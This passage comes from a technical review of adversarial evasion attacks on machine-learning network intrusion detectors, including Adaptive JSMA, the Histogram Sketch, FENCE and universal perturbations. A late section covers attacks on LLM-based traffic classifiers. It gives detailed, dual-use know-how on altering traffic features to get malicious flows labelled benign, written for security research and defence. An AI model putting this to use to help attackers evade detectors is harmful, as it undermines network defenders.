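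Switching a record from TCP to UDP may do more damage than the reverse. The paper's list of features that UDP allows has no byte counts, so the switch would set them to zero, but a DNS query sent over UDP has to contain some bytes. The list may be incomplete, since it names eight basic features for UDP and the paper counts 12.

The printed algorithm can also leave the old service on alongside the new one when both use TCP. If the attack turns on IRC in an HTTP record, no line turns HTTP off, because TCP allows both. The paper describes a change of service as a switch, so the code may handle this elsewhere. In their review of earlier attacks in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) also found it unclear how the method enforces the constraints and validates its examples.

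### The Histogram Sketch

The Adaptive JSMA has to search for a new perturbation for every record. Sheatsley and colleagues also wanted a universal perturbation, a single change that works on many records. They first applied every perturbation the attack had found to every record in the test set, and a handful worked on almost all of them. These mostly changed the features that the Adaptive JSMA changed most often.

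That observation led to the Histogram Sketch, which takes three steps:

1. Run the Adaptive JSMA on a set of records and note every feature it changes, and in which direction, including the changes made to resolve constraints.
2. Count how often each change occurs.
3. Apply the $n$ most frequent changes, as one fixed perturbation, to new records.

The counts stayed much the same when Sheatsley and colleagues reshuffled the training data, changed the training settings or used different subsets of adversarial examples. The researchers suggest that a defender could use the histogram to find which changes a detector is most vulnerable to.

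Reusing one perturbation makes the constraints harder to keep. A change that turns on IRC must also turn off the new record's original service, which varies between records. A list of six fixed changes cannot include every possible original service, so the method needs a further repair step, which the paper does not describe. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the sketch ignores mathematical relations among features, which its own universal perturbation is designed to keep.

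### Results on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15

Sheatsley and colleagues trained five small neural networks on each dataset, each on a different fifth of the training records. Each network classified records as benign or as one of several attack types. Average test accuracy was 77% on NSL-KDD and 75% on UNSW-NB15, close to the best published results that the paper cites for similar networks (77.41% and 81.34%). The researchers attacked half of the test records with the Adaptive JSMA and tested the sketch on the other half. In every case the goal was to have malicious records labelled benign.

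The paper gives details for one NSL-KDD network, whose half of the test set held 11,272 records, 4,856 of them benign. Of the 6,416 malicious records, the network labelled 2,532 (39%) as benign before any attack. The Adaptive JSMA attacked the remaining 3,884 and succeeded on 99% of them, changing 4.18 of the 123 columns on average.

The success rate was 100% for denial-of-service attacks, 99% for probes and 100% for attempts to gain access from outside. The journal version gives 3.99% for attempts by an ordinary user to gain administrator rights, which is probably a misprint for 99%. The 2020 version lists the same results by class number, as in "2:99%", and its entry for class 3 reads "3.99%" where "3:99%" would fit the pattern.

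Sheatsley and colleagues also tested whether examples made for one network fooled other models. The table shows averages over the five source networks, calculated from the paper's individual results. The sketch used six changes on NSL-KDD and nine on UNSW-NB15.

| Model tested | NSL-KDD, Adaptive JSMA | NSL-KDD, sketch | UNSW-NB15, Adaptive JSMA | UNSW-NB15, sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network attacked | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
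| The other four networks | 68% | 100% | 79% | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 36% | 81% | 65% | 86% |
| Support vector machine | 43% | 86% | 67% | 99% |
| Decision tree | 33% | 27% | 17% | 23% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 25% | 38% | 38% | 42% |

The sketch transfers better in most cases. Sheatsley and colleagues think this is because the Adaptive JSMA stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the record just across one network's decision boundary. Another model's boundary may be slightly different. The sketch makes all its changes even after the label changes, so it tends to push records further across. Decision trees resisted both attacks fairly well.

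The transfer rates may be overstated. They are a share of the examples that fooled the first network, and the formula does not exclude records that the second model had already mislabelled before any change. There could be many such records, because these detectors miss so many unmodified attacks.

Nearly all the adversarial examples from the detailed NSL-KDD run set the service to IRC and raised the number of operations on access-control files. In the dataset, records with these values are overwhelmingly benign. The model had apparently learned to treat the values as signs of harmless traffic, which the attack exploited. A sketch with only three changes sometimes fooled a model on more than 80% of the test records. Part of the high success rate therefore comes from the skewed contents of an old dataset.

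### Whether these constraints protect a detector

To judge the effect of constraints, Sheatsley and colleagues compared network records with images, which have no such rules. The Adaptive JSMA succeeded on 99% to 100% of network records, 99% to 100% of handwritten digits and 94% to 99% of traffic signs. Attacking the same detector with and without the rules would be a cleaner test, because image classifiers differ from intrusion detectors in many other ways, including the number of inputs. Still, the rules can't have lowered the success rate on network records much, since it was near 100%. If they made the attack harder, it would have had to change more features, but the paper doesn't report how many it changes without the rules.

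The evidence supports the conclusion that rules about protocols do not protect these detectors. This conclusion doesn't extend to network constraints in general, because these rules can't express arithmetic relationships between features. Each set $Y_i$ depends only on the protocol. Suppose the training data contain two TCP records, one with 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 600 bytes, and the other with 30 packets, 30,000 bytes and a mean of 1,000. Any rule of this form that accepts both must also accept a record with 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean of 1,000, since each value is allowed with TCP, and adding more data would not change this.

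The same problem affects features that are in NSL-KDD. One column gives the share of recent connections that went to the same service, and another gives the share that went to different services. Sheatsley and colleagues note that the two are closely tied, but the attack can raise the first to 100% and leave the second at 50%. Grini and colleagues, who reused the rule form in 2025, also note that this form focuses less on duration, packet sizes and byte counts.

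The Adaptive JSMA also omits some relations that involve flags. In NSL-KDD, a TCP connection that the other side rejects carries zero bytes. The attack could set the "rejected" flag on a record with 500 bytes, because TCP allows both values. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned that rule and thousands of others from the data, and concluded that constraints add robustness.

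### Whether the altered record is still an attack

Changing the service can also change what the traffic does. Someone guessing FTP passwords has to connect to an FTP server. If the attack on the detector changes the service to IRC, the new record describes a connection to a chat server, where those guesses would achieve nothing. "Benign" may then be the correct label, as with the distorted denial-of-service rows that Catillo and colleagues warned about.

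Sheatsley and colleagues agree that an altered flow must keep its attack behaviour. They did not directly test whether their altered flows do, partly because the computers and software behind NSL-KDD are so out of date that a rebuilt network would behave differently. They suggest that the traffic generator used to make UNSW-NB15 could produce flows matching the altered records, but they did not try it.

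Instead, they asked whether the attack would still work if most features could not be changed. They argued that if it did, freezing the features an attack depends on would not protect the detector. They trained a new network on all of NSL-KDD's training data and selected 317 malicious records that it classified correctly and with the most confidence. They then ran the Adaptive JSMA with random sets of features frozen, up to 1,500 sets for each size. They tried 55,723 sets in total, or about 17.7 million attacks.

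The success rate began to fall substantially when the attack could change only about 12 of the 41 original features, and with five it was slightly under 50%. A random set of five features includes the service or the count of access-control operations only 23% of the time, so the attack must often have succeeded without changing either. This is good evidence that the network's weakness goes beyond the attack's two most common changes.

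It is weaker evidence that real attacks could evade the detector. The printed algorithm changes the protocol and resets forbidden features without checking whether they are frozen, so some of these runs may have changed more than the five features allowed. The figure is also an average over random sets of features, many of which let the attack change something essential, such as the service. For the FTP example, a more direct test would freeze the protocol, the service and the features that record failed logins, then measure how often the attack succeeds by changing only the remaining features.

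## Updating related features together: FENCE on botnet traffic

The Adaptive JSMA's rules cannot require a mean to agree with its total. FENCE, which Chernikova and Oprea first posted in 2019 and published in a journal in 2022, handles such relations. Whenever it changes a feature, it also updates the dependent features, so the row should meet the listed constraints throughout the search. Chernikova and Oprea tested it mainly on a detector of botnet traffic, which comes from infected computers that an attacker controls remotely.

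### How the search works

FENCE is a white-box attack that groups dependent features into families. Features in a family have to change together, but they can change independently of features outside it. Before the attack, an analyst defines the families and chooses a representative feature for each. In the botnet data, each port has its own family, and the representative is the number of packets sent on that port.

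The search then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's malicious score with respect to every mutable feature, and pick the feature with the largest gradient.
2. Find that feature's family and move the family's representative, $x_j$, against its own gradient: $x_j' = x_j - \alpha \nabla_j$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. Update the rest of the family by rule.
4. Measure the $L_2$ distance from the original row. If it exceeds the budget, go back, halve the change to the representative and update the family again, until the row fits.
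5. Stop if the detector now labels the row benign. Otherwise, drop the feature picked in step 1 from the list of candidates and start again.

If the feature picked in step 1 has no family, FENCE takes an ordinary gradient step and projects the row back into the budget. Once the attack succeeds, a final function converts the row into raw data, such as entries in a connection log.

"Largest" in step 1 presumably means largest in magnitude, although the pseudocode doesn't take absolute values. An attacker who can only add traffic needs features that lower the malicious score when they increase, and those features have negative gradients.

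Step 4, which Chernikova and Oprea call a binary search, halves the change until it fits and then stops. It doesn't test any value between that change and the last one that was too large, so it can leave much of the budget unused.

### The update rules

Each type of dependency has its own update rule:

| Dependency | Condition | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Range | $a \le x \le b$ | Move $x$ to the nearer limit if it is outside |
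| Ratio | $a \le x/y \le b$ | Move $x$ by its gradient, then keep it between $ay$ and $by$ |
| One-hot | Every column is 0 or 1, and they sum to 1 | Leave exactly one column at 1 |
| Statistical | minimum ≤ average ≤ maximum | Set the average to total / count, then lower the minimum or raise the maximum if the newly added value lies beyond it |
| Non-linear | $x_i = x_j / x_k$ | Move $x_j$ by its gradient, keep $x_k$ fixed and recalculate $x_i$ |

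FENCE also supports weighted sums, such as fractions that must add up to 1, and combinations of these types. The ratio rule enforces the 1,500-byte limit on packet size.

The printed pseudocode for FENCE has errors in two procedures, both of which the accompanying text describes correctly. The procedure for ratios limits $x$ correctly, but its last line overwrites the result with the unlimited value. The halving loop subtracts each smaller step without first restoring the row's old value, so the representative moves further away instead of coming back.

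### One family worked by hand

Suppose an infected computer makes four connections to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and sends 500, 700, 900 and 1,900 bytes. FENCE tries adding a fifth connection with six packets of 1,000 bytes each. Each feature is rescaled by its range, which is 50 for connections, 100 for packets, 50,000 for total bytes, and 10,000 for the mean, minimum and maximum bytes. The $L_2$ budget is 0.25.

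| Feature | Before | 6 packets added | 3 packets added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Packets | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Total bytes | 4,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Mean bytes per connection | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Minimum bytes in a connection | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Maximum bytes in a connection | 1,900 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| $L_2$ distance from the original | 0 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

A change of six packets exceeds the budget, mainly because the maximum rises so much. FENCE halves the change to three packets, recalculates the feature family and accepts the row. A change of four packets would also have fit the budget, at a distance of 0.24, but the search doesn't try it.

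Adding a connection can raise the total and the maximum but never lower them, and can lower the minimum but never raise it. The mean can move either way. If only a higher minimum would fool the detector, adding connections won't help, however large the budget.

### Two ways to describe the CTU-13 traffic

Chernikova and Oprea used the three CTU-13 scenarios that contain Neris, a botnet that sends spam and generates fake clicks on adverts. They trained on two scenarios and tested on the third, so the test rows came from a separate capture. The data come from Zeek, a network monitor that writes one log entry for each connection.

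In the simpler representation, each row is a single connection. It has one-hot columns for the port and the connection type, along with the duration and the bytes and packets in each direction. The attacker can change only the bytes sent, packets sent and duration. These three features form one family, with packets sent as its representative. The limits on a connection's duration for a given number of packets come from the training data.

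The other representation summarises all of a computer's network traffic during a short time window in a single row. It comes from *On Designing Machine Learning Models for Malicious Network Traffic Classification* (Ongun et al., 2019), which groups connections by destination port. Grouping them by destination address would require new columns whenever a computer contacted a new address. For each port, the row records the sum, minimum and maximum of bytes, packets and durations, as well as counts such as the number of distinct source ports. Incoming and outgoing traffic have separate columns.

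This gives 756 features over 17 common ports and a category for all other ports. That category apparently counts as an eighteenth group, since 756 is 18 × 42. The attacker can change 432 features, 24 per group, all describing sent traffic. Chernikova and Oprea give the time window as one minute, but their row counts exactly match Ongun and colleagues' 30-second data.

Aggregation makes Neris much easier to detect. Ongun and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malicious rows caught). On the three test scenarios, a random forest's F1 score rose from 0.65, 0.58 and 0.80 with single connections to 0.98, 0.95 and 0.94 with aggregated traffic.

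### Why the attacker may only add traffic

Chernikova and Oprea let the attacker add traffic but not remove any, because deleting or shortening the botnet's connections could stop it from sending spam. The attacker can add bytes or packets to a single connection or make it last longer. For aggregated rows, the attacker can add new connections within the same time window. When Simonetto and colleagues reused the aggregated data, they kept a similar condition that an attacker cannot reduce the number of connections.

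The attacker controls the infected computer and an outside address that receives the extra traffic, but cannot edit the logs. For simplicity, Chernikova and Oprea assume the outside address never replies, so the added connections have zero received packets and bytes.

When a row aggregates many connections, the altered row probably still describes an attack, because all the original connections remain and the spam still goes out. This is less certain when a row describes a single connection, because the attacker pads the malicious connection itself. The connection may or may not still serve its purpose, depending on what the receiving server does with the extra data.

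### Results on Neris

Chernikova and Oprea compared FENCE with two baselines that also update each family of related features together. One picks features at random instead of by gradient. The other also draws the size of each change from a normal distribution.

| | Single connections | Aggregated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Features the attacker can change | 3 | 432 |
| Detector's F1 score before the attack | 0.70 | 0.97 |
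| FENCE's success rate | 100% at $L_2$ distance 2 | 99% at distance 16 |
| Baselines | 73% at distance 2, with random features and sizes | Both performed poorly |

The result for single connections is weak evidence about strong detectors, because the detector tested had an F1 score of 0.70 and was already making many mistakes. The aggregated result is more informative because its detector, a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, caught 397 of the 407 malicious test rows before the attack. The distances of 2 and 16 don't show which detector is harder to fool, since they are measured over different sets of features.

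The researchers also tracked the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random malicious row a higher malicious score than a random benign one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

| Largest $L_2$ distance allowed | AUC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.12 |

At distance 12, the detector ranks most altered botnet rows as less suspicious than ordinary traffic. Because FENCE stops as soon as the label changes, the low AUC suggests that a single update to a port's family often moves a row far past the threshold. Rows that ended up just past it would probably still rank as more suspicious than most benign rows.

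FENCE most often changed ports 443 and 80, both used for web traffic. It changed about three ports on average at some smaller distance limits but only one at limits above 12, where it could make a larger change to a single port. In Ongun and colleagues' random forest, the most important features for detecting Neris all concerned port 25, which carries email. FENCE could apparently hide the spam without changing the port 25 features, by adding enough web traffic elsewhere in the row.

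At distances above 10, every successful attack needed at most 12 new connections. This number depends partly on how many connections FENCE is set to add to a port at once, and it doesn't measure the size of those connections. In one example, the added log entry has 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each, sent over 432 seconds. Twelve such connections would contain 1,044 packets and about 1.35 megabytes. An infected computer could easily send that much, but it is far more than the 67, 707 and 20,768 bytes sent in the three original connections shown for comparison.

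### Updating during the search or afterwards

FENCE's other test used a detector of malicious web domains, trained on a company's logs. It shows the importance of updating the families during the search. Chernikova and Oprea first ran Carlini and Wagner's attack without any constraints. It fooled the detector in 98% of cases at distance 20, but the altered rows broke the constraints. One row had a single computer making 233.56 connections to a domain but an average of 59.94 connections per computer, when the two numbers should be equal.

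They then repaired the results of that attack by keeping each family's representative feature and recalculating the others. Only 2 of the 412 attacked rows still evaded the detector. FENCE, which applies the same rules after every step, succeeded on 98.3% at the same distance. The unconstrained attack had relied on combinations of values that the repair removed, and because the repair came after the attack had finished, the attack could not search for others.

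Two baselines replaced parts of FENCE with random choices. Picking features at random still gave a 91.7% success rate on this detector, but randomising the size of the changes as well reduced it to 57%. The choice of feature therefore mattered less here than the size and direction of the change. Both baselines did badly on aggregated botnet traffic, where there are many more features to choose from and most ports may be useless.

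### What the guarantee covers

Chernikova and Oprea state that FENCE guarantees feasible examples by design. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) provides some outside support. It checked botnet examples against the constraints that Simonetto and colleagues had written for the same features, and all of FENCE's examples passed while none of PGD's did. But the guarantee covers only the dependencies the analyst has written down, and several are missing or doubtful.

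One gap in FENCE is that none of its listed dependency types requires a count to be a whole number. In the domain example, Chernikova and Oprea list 233.56 as the correct number of connections and correct the average to match. The two features are then consistent, but real traffic can't contain a fraction of a connection.

The published steps for the botnet attack update connections, packets, bytes and durations, but not the number of distinct source ports or outside addresses, which Ongun and colleagues include in their 756 features. If one computer opens twelve simultaneous connections to port 443 at the same address, each needs a different source port, so adding connections should usually raise at least one of these two counts. The code may still update them.

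The statistical rule can also give the wrong minimum for a port with no earlier traffic. Suppose the port's minimum is stored as zero and the attacker adds 12 connections of 112,404 bytes each. The true minimum becomes 112,404, but the rule takes the smaller of the old minimum and the new value, so the stored minimum stays at zero.

It is less clear whether the missing replies are a fault. In an ordinary TCP connection, the receiver has to answer before the sender transmits data, so 87 data packets with no reply look suspicious. However, one of the original log entries records 110 packets sent and none received, perhaps because the monitor missed part of the exchange. An attacker who controls both ends could also craft the packets. Sending the added connections over a network and extracting the features again would have settled the question, but Chernikova and Oprea report no such test.

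Changing families and independent features together can also break the relations within a family. The usual $L_2$ projection shrinks all changes by the same factor, including those FENCE has already made to a family. In the worked example, halving every change from the three-packet row gives 5,500 bytes over 4.5 connections and a mean of 1,200, but the mean should be about 1,222 (5,500 / 4.5). This could affect the domain attack, which also changes independent features such as a domain's registration age. It doesn't affect the aggregated botnet attack, because every mutable feature there belongs to a port's family.

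To use FENCE on a new kind of data, an analyst must define the attack's objective, the families and their representatives, the update function for each family, and the conversion back to raw data. Chernikova and Oprea describe the basic rules as reusable building blocks. However, Simonetto and colleagues say the released code is too closely tied to botnet data for reuse elsewhere, and Dyrmishi and colleagues expect a user to rewrite most of the components. Both groups include developers of a competing general method, but their objection is consistent with how much FENCE requires an analyst to define.

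### Training on invalid examples

A common defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. Each FENCE example takes 0.95 seconds to produce, compared with 0.12 seconds for a PGD example. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore asked whether training a botnet detector on PGD examples, which break the constraints, would protect it against FENCE.

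The botnet experiment used only two attacks, PGD and FENCE. The researchers trained one network normally, one with PGD and one with FENCE, then attacked all three with FENCE. They did this for the CTU-13 botnets Neris, Rbot and Virut. Both attacks had an $L_2$ budget of 12 and ran for 5 iterations during training, while FENCE ran for 100 iterations in the final test.

In the table, robust accuracy is the share of FENCE's altered rows that the detector still flags. The AUC is measured on unaltered traffic and given in percent.

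| Botnet | Training | AUC | Robust accuracy against FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Normal | 97.54 | 0% |
| Neris | PGD | 97.30 | 100% |
| Neris | FENCE | 96.61 | 100% |
| Rbot | Normal | 63.52 | 84.85% |
| Rbot | PGD | 63.52 | 100% |
| Rbot | FENCE | 59.64 | 100% |
| Virut | Normal | 79.96 | 70.84% |
| Virut | PGD | 78.75 | 100% |
| Virut | FENCE | 71.91 | 100% |

Training with PGD protected all three detectors and reduced accuracy on ordinary traffic less than training with FENCE did. The exact figures are uncertain, because the paper's text gives 96% for PGD and 95.30% for FENCE in one place and 99.70% in another. Neris is the best evidence, because its normally trained detector worked well on clean traffic and failed completely under attack, while the Rbot detector was not much better than guessing to begin with.

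Training on invalid examples can help because a detector that resisted every change within the budget would also resist the valid ones. PGD training doesn't guarantee such resistance, because it only uses the examples that PGD finds. Here, PGD's changes pointed in much the same direction as FENCE's. The average cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when the directions are identical, was 0.88 for Neris, 0.97 for Rbot and 0.90 for Virut.

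Dyrmishi and colleagues also describe the two attacks as similarly aggressive, meaning that they move rows about equally far relative to the nearest benign row. Their numbers support this for Rbot (0.06 for PGD and 0.09 for FENCE) but not for Neris (0.12 and 0.49), where FENCE moved rows about four times as far. The shared direction therefore seems the better explanation.

Both attacks changed the total bytes sent on port 443 more than any other feature. The detector seems to have treated heavy web traffic as a sign of a harmless computer, much as the NSL-KDD detector treated the IRC service. PGD could expose this weakness without satisfying any relations among features, and training on its examples could then correct it.

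The budget of 12 came from the FENCE paper, and Dyrmishi and colleagues applied it to standardised features, where a distance of 1 is one standard deviation. Chernikova and Oprea probably used a similar scale. If each feature ran from 0 to 1, changing all 24 mutable features on one port by their full range would give a distance of only 4.9, yet the AUC fell sharply when the budget rose from 10 to 12. Simonetto and colleagues used a 0-to-1 scale for this dataset, so their budget of 4 cannot be compared directly with the budget of 12.

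A robust accuracy of 100% against FENCE doesn't rule out other valid evasions. FENCE follows the gradient and changes one family of related features at a time, while later attacks on the same features add penalties for broken constraints or use evolutionary search. The benefit of PGD training may also not carry over to other kinds of data. When Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a Windows malware detector on PGD examples, its robust accuracy against an attack that edits real program files rose only from 76.25% to 76.83%. Training on that attack's own examples raised it to 95.24%.

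## Changing free features and recalculating the rest

FENCE needs a new set of update rules for every kind of data. A simpler scheme sorts the table's columns into three groups once, before the attack starts. The attack changes the first group freely, recalculates the second from the first, and leaves the third fixed. The results depend on which columns go in each group and on when the recalculation happens.

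### Sorting the columns

Zhang and colleagues used this division in 2025 on CICIDS2018, an extended version of the CIC-IDS2017 benchmark. Their detector has 76 input features. The attacker changes five of them: the number of packets in each direction, the number of bytes in each direction, and the duration. Eight more follow by formula:

| Recalculated feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Forward packets per second | forward packets / duration |
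| Backward packets per second | backward packets / duration |
| Packets per second | sum of the two rates above |
| Bytes per second | all bytes / duration |
| Mean packet size | all bytes / all packets |
| Mean forward packet size | forward bytes / forward packets |
| Mean backward packet size | backward bytes / backward packets |
| Download/upload ratio | backward packets / forward packets, without the decimals |

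The remaining 63 features stay fixed.

Zhang and colleagues had to work out the formulas because they found none in the dataset's documentation. A small mistake in a formula can make every altered row invalid. For example, ten packets have nine gaps between them, so if they span 2 seconds, the average time between packets is 0.222 seconds. Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe this average as the duration divided by the number of packets, which would give 0.2 seconds.

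Researchers also disagree about what an attacker can change. Backward packets and bytes describe the victim's replies, and *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* does not let the attacker change them. Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers can pad or split packets, inject traffic and adjust its timing. Their argument is convincing for the forward direction. An attacker might get a longer reply by requesting a larger file, but usually can't choose the reply's exact length.

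The division doesn't have to be strict. *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection* (Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith, 2020) instead includes the difficulty of changing each feature in the attack's objective. Some diffusion-based generators use a similar division. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026), for example, alters only relatively independent features.

### The order of operations

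A careful attack repeats five operations:

1. Perturb the free features.
2. Clip each of them to its allowed range and to the budget.
3. Round the counts to whole numbers.
4. Recalculate the dependent features.
5. Check the budget again, this time over every column.

The invented flow has 10 packets and 6,000 bytes and lasts 2 seconds. With the same ranges as before and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.04, the attack can change the count by up to 1.6 packets, the total by up to 2,400 bytes and the duration by up to 0.8 seconds. Suppose its proposed values are 8.3 packets, 6,900.5 bytes and 1.5 seconds.

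| After this operation | Packets | Bytes | Seconds | Mean size | Bytes per second | Packets per second | Largest rescaled change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 6,000 | 2 | 600 | 3,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Perturb | 8.3 | 6,900.5 | 1.5 | | | | |
| Clip | 8.4 | 6,900.5 | 1.5 | | | | |
| Round | 9 | 6,900 | 1.5 | | | | |
| Recalculate | 9 | 6,900 | 1.5 | 766.7 | 4,600 | 6 | 0.111 |
| Halve the clipped change, round and recalculate | 10 | 6,450 | 1.75 | 645 | 3,685.7 | 5.7 | 0.03 |

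Rounding 8.4 packets to the nearest whole number would give 8, which is outside the budget. The attack therefore rounds towards the original value, as *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) does in its repair step.

The first recalculated row fails the final check because its mean packet size rose by 166.7 bytes, or 0.111 on the rescaled feature. Checking only the free features would have missed this. The attack then halves the changes to the free features and recalculates the rest. Halving the changes to all six columns instead would break the relations between them. FENCE can cause the same problem when it projects a whole row back into the budget.

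### When recalculation undoes the evasion

A change that helps the attacker in one column can hurt the attacker more through the columns calculated from it. Suppose a detector's suspicion score is twice the rescaled mean packet size minus the rescaled byte count. An attack based only on the byte count would add bytes to lower the score. Adding 600 bytes lowers the score by 0.01 directly, but it also raises the rescaled mean by 0.04, which adds 0.08. The score therefore rises by 0.07.

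The attack can avoid this by including the recalculation in its gradient. If $R$ is the set of recalculated features and $r_j$ is the formula for feature $j$ in terms of the free features, the full effect of a free feature $x_i$ on the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{dL}{dx_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j \in R} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\partial r_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The same rule applies to the suspicion score. The direct effect of the byte count is −1. Each unit of rescaled bytes also adds 4 units of rescaled mean size, which has a weight of 2, so the full effect is −1 + 2 × 4 = 7. The attack should therefore remove bytes. Masking the gradient (setting it to zero for every feature that isn't free) omits the effects that pass through recalculated features, so the result can have the wrong sign, as −1 does here.

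### Universal perturbations on reinforcement-learning detectors

Zhang and colleagues attacked a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate the reward for each possible action. Here the two actions are labelling a flow benign or malicious. The network receives flows in random order, so its label for one has no effect on the next, and training gives future rewards a weight of only 0.001. This makes it close to an ordinary classifier. It has four layers of 64 units and correctly labelled 99.78% of 388,360 test flows, 38% of which were malicious.

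Like the Histogram Sketch, the attack computes a universal perturbation. It starts from zero and goes through a random 0.1% of the training rows. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change a row's label, the attack runs a masked FGSM step towards "benign", adds the result to the perturbation and projects it back into an $L_\infty$ budget. Only the changes to the five free features can be the same for every row, because their effect on the other features varies by row. For instance, an extra 600 bytes raises the rate by 300 bytes per second in a 2-second flow but only 60 in a 10-second flow.

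A customised version of the attack has a different objective. It maximises the Pearson correlation between the network's last-hidden-layer activations for the altered row and those for the perturbation fed in as a row of its own, so that the perturbation dominates the network's decision. This objective doesn't include the benign label, so the attack presumably works because the network classifies the perturbation by itself as benign.

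The table gives approximate results at a budget of 0.04. Results for the universal attacks are averages over 80 runs. All the attacks used the same division of features.

| Attack | Malicious rows labelled benign |
|---|---|
| FGSM and BIM, with a separate change for each row | 40% |
| Basic universal perturbation | 40% |
| Two universal baselines that make activations differ from those of the clean row | 45% |
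| Two universal baselines that raise activations throughout the network | 75% |
| Customised universal perturbation | 90% |

FGSM and BIM are the only attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran both with and without the constraints. The constraints reduced BIM's performance by over 50%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the smaller set of features it could change. But their results suggest that BIM also searched poorly. The customised universal perturbation fooled the detector on about 90% of malicious rows within the same budget, and BIM could have used it on every row. BIM therefore missed adversarial examples for at least half of the malicious rows. This may be partly because the masked gradient leaves out the eight recalculated features.

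The 90% is still not a valid success rate, because the published procedure has no rounding step and does not check the budget after recalculation. With the ranges used earlier, a 6,000-byte flow lasting 0.1 seconds would be allowed to last 0.8 seconds longer. Its rate would then fall from 60,000 to 6,667 bytes per second, which is a rescaled change of 0.53 against a budget of 0.04.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, kept the same division but changed the objective and switched to $L_2$ budgets between 0.04 and 0.15. Probabilistic robustness is the share of points near a row that the detector still labels correctly. To lower it, the attack tries to push rows deep into the region where the detector makes mistakes:

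1. For each training row in a small sample that the current perturbation fails to change, run PGD ten times from different starting points.
2. From each adversarial example, step back until the network gives the correct label again, and record the distance.
3. Keep the example with the largest distance, and compute how that distance changes with each input feature.
4. Mask this gradient so that only the five free features remain, and add a step in its direction to the universal perturbation.

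The recorded distance is at best an upper limit on the radius of the region in which misclassification is guaranteed, though the paper describes it as the radius itself. Stepping back until the label is correct finds one correctly labelled point at that distance, but there may be closer ones in other directions. PGD also searches all 76 features at this stage, so the region may consist largely of invalid rows.

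At a budget of 0.09, the new attack got about 72% of malicious rows labelled benign, the same as the customised attack from 2025. It beat that attack at larger budgets and the four other baselines at every budget. An extension called PX-UAP measures which features contribute most to a "benign" label and allocates more of the budget to them. It worked best with only the top three features, and improved the attack by about 10% at the smallest budgets. On two other datasets, the new attacks reached about 43% (NSL-KDD) and 78% (UNSW-NB15). Zhang and colleagues did not run the attacks without the constraints, so the results don't show how much the constraints lowered the success rate.

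After recalculation, the 2026 attack enforces its $L_2$ budget by projecting the perturbation onto it. If the projection shrinks the recalculated features along with the free ones, it can break the relations that recalculation restored. The printed algorithm also recalculates the universal perturbation once and adds it to every row, although the correct change in a rate depends on the row. This may be shorthand, since the accompanying text describes recalculation for each row.

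### Freezing dependent features in attacks on language models

Some detectors pass the flow record to a large language model as text and ask for a label. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, tested seven such models. The study sorts features by how much control the attacker has:

- The attacker directly controls features such as source bytes and packet counts.
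- The attacker can influence rates and other aggregate statistics only indirectly.
- The attacker has no control over the victim's replies or the network's delays.

The attack changes only the directly controllable features (20 of 41 in NSL-KDD and 15 of 41 in UNSW-NB15) and keeps the others fixed.

Li created adversarial examples using a surrogate model, XGBoost, and then tested them on the language models, which were not queried during the search. The table shows the results for a version of PGD that estimates gradients from the surrogate's outputs. The rates are averages over $L_\infty$ budgets from 0.01 to 0.5 and include both benign and malicious rows that the target had originally labelled correctly. LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, is a conventional detector included for comparison.

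| Dataset | Language models | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% |

More than 500,000 adversarial examples had a constraint violation rate of 0%, but this means only that the attack never changed a frozen feature. Li describes the figure as a check on the code and states that the attack does not fully enforce whole-number values, relations among features or the traffic's malicious purpose.

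Freezing the indirectly controllable features can make a row invalid. In UNSW-NB15, the attack can change the source bytes but not the source load, which is the average bits sent per second. If a flow sends 6,000 bytes in 2 seconds, its load is 24,000 bits per second. Sending 6,600 bytes should raise the load to 26,400, but the mask keeps it at 24,000. The row would be consistent only if the attack could also lengthen the flow to 2.2 seconds. Recalculating the load, as Zhang and colleagues do with rates, would keep the row consistent.

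Li tested the effect of rounding counts to whole numbers on NSL-KDD, where 17 of the free features are integers. Rounding made no measurable difference at a budget of 0.01. It lowered the success rate by 3.6% at 0.05 and by 22% to 26% at 0.15 and above. Li did not restore any arithmetic relations in this test, so the results do not show how many of the successful examples would pass a full validity check.

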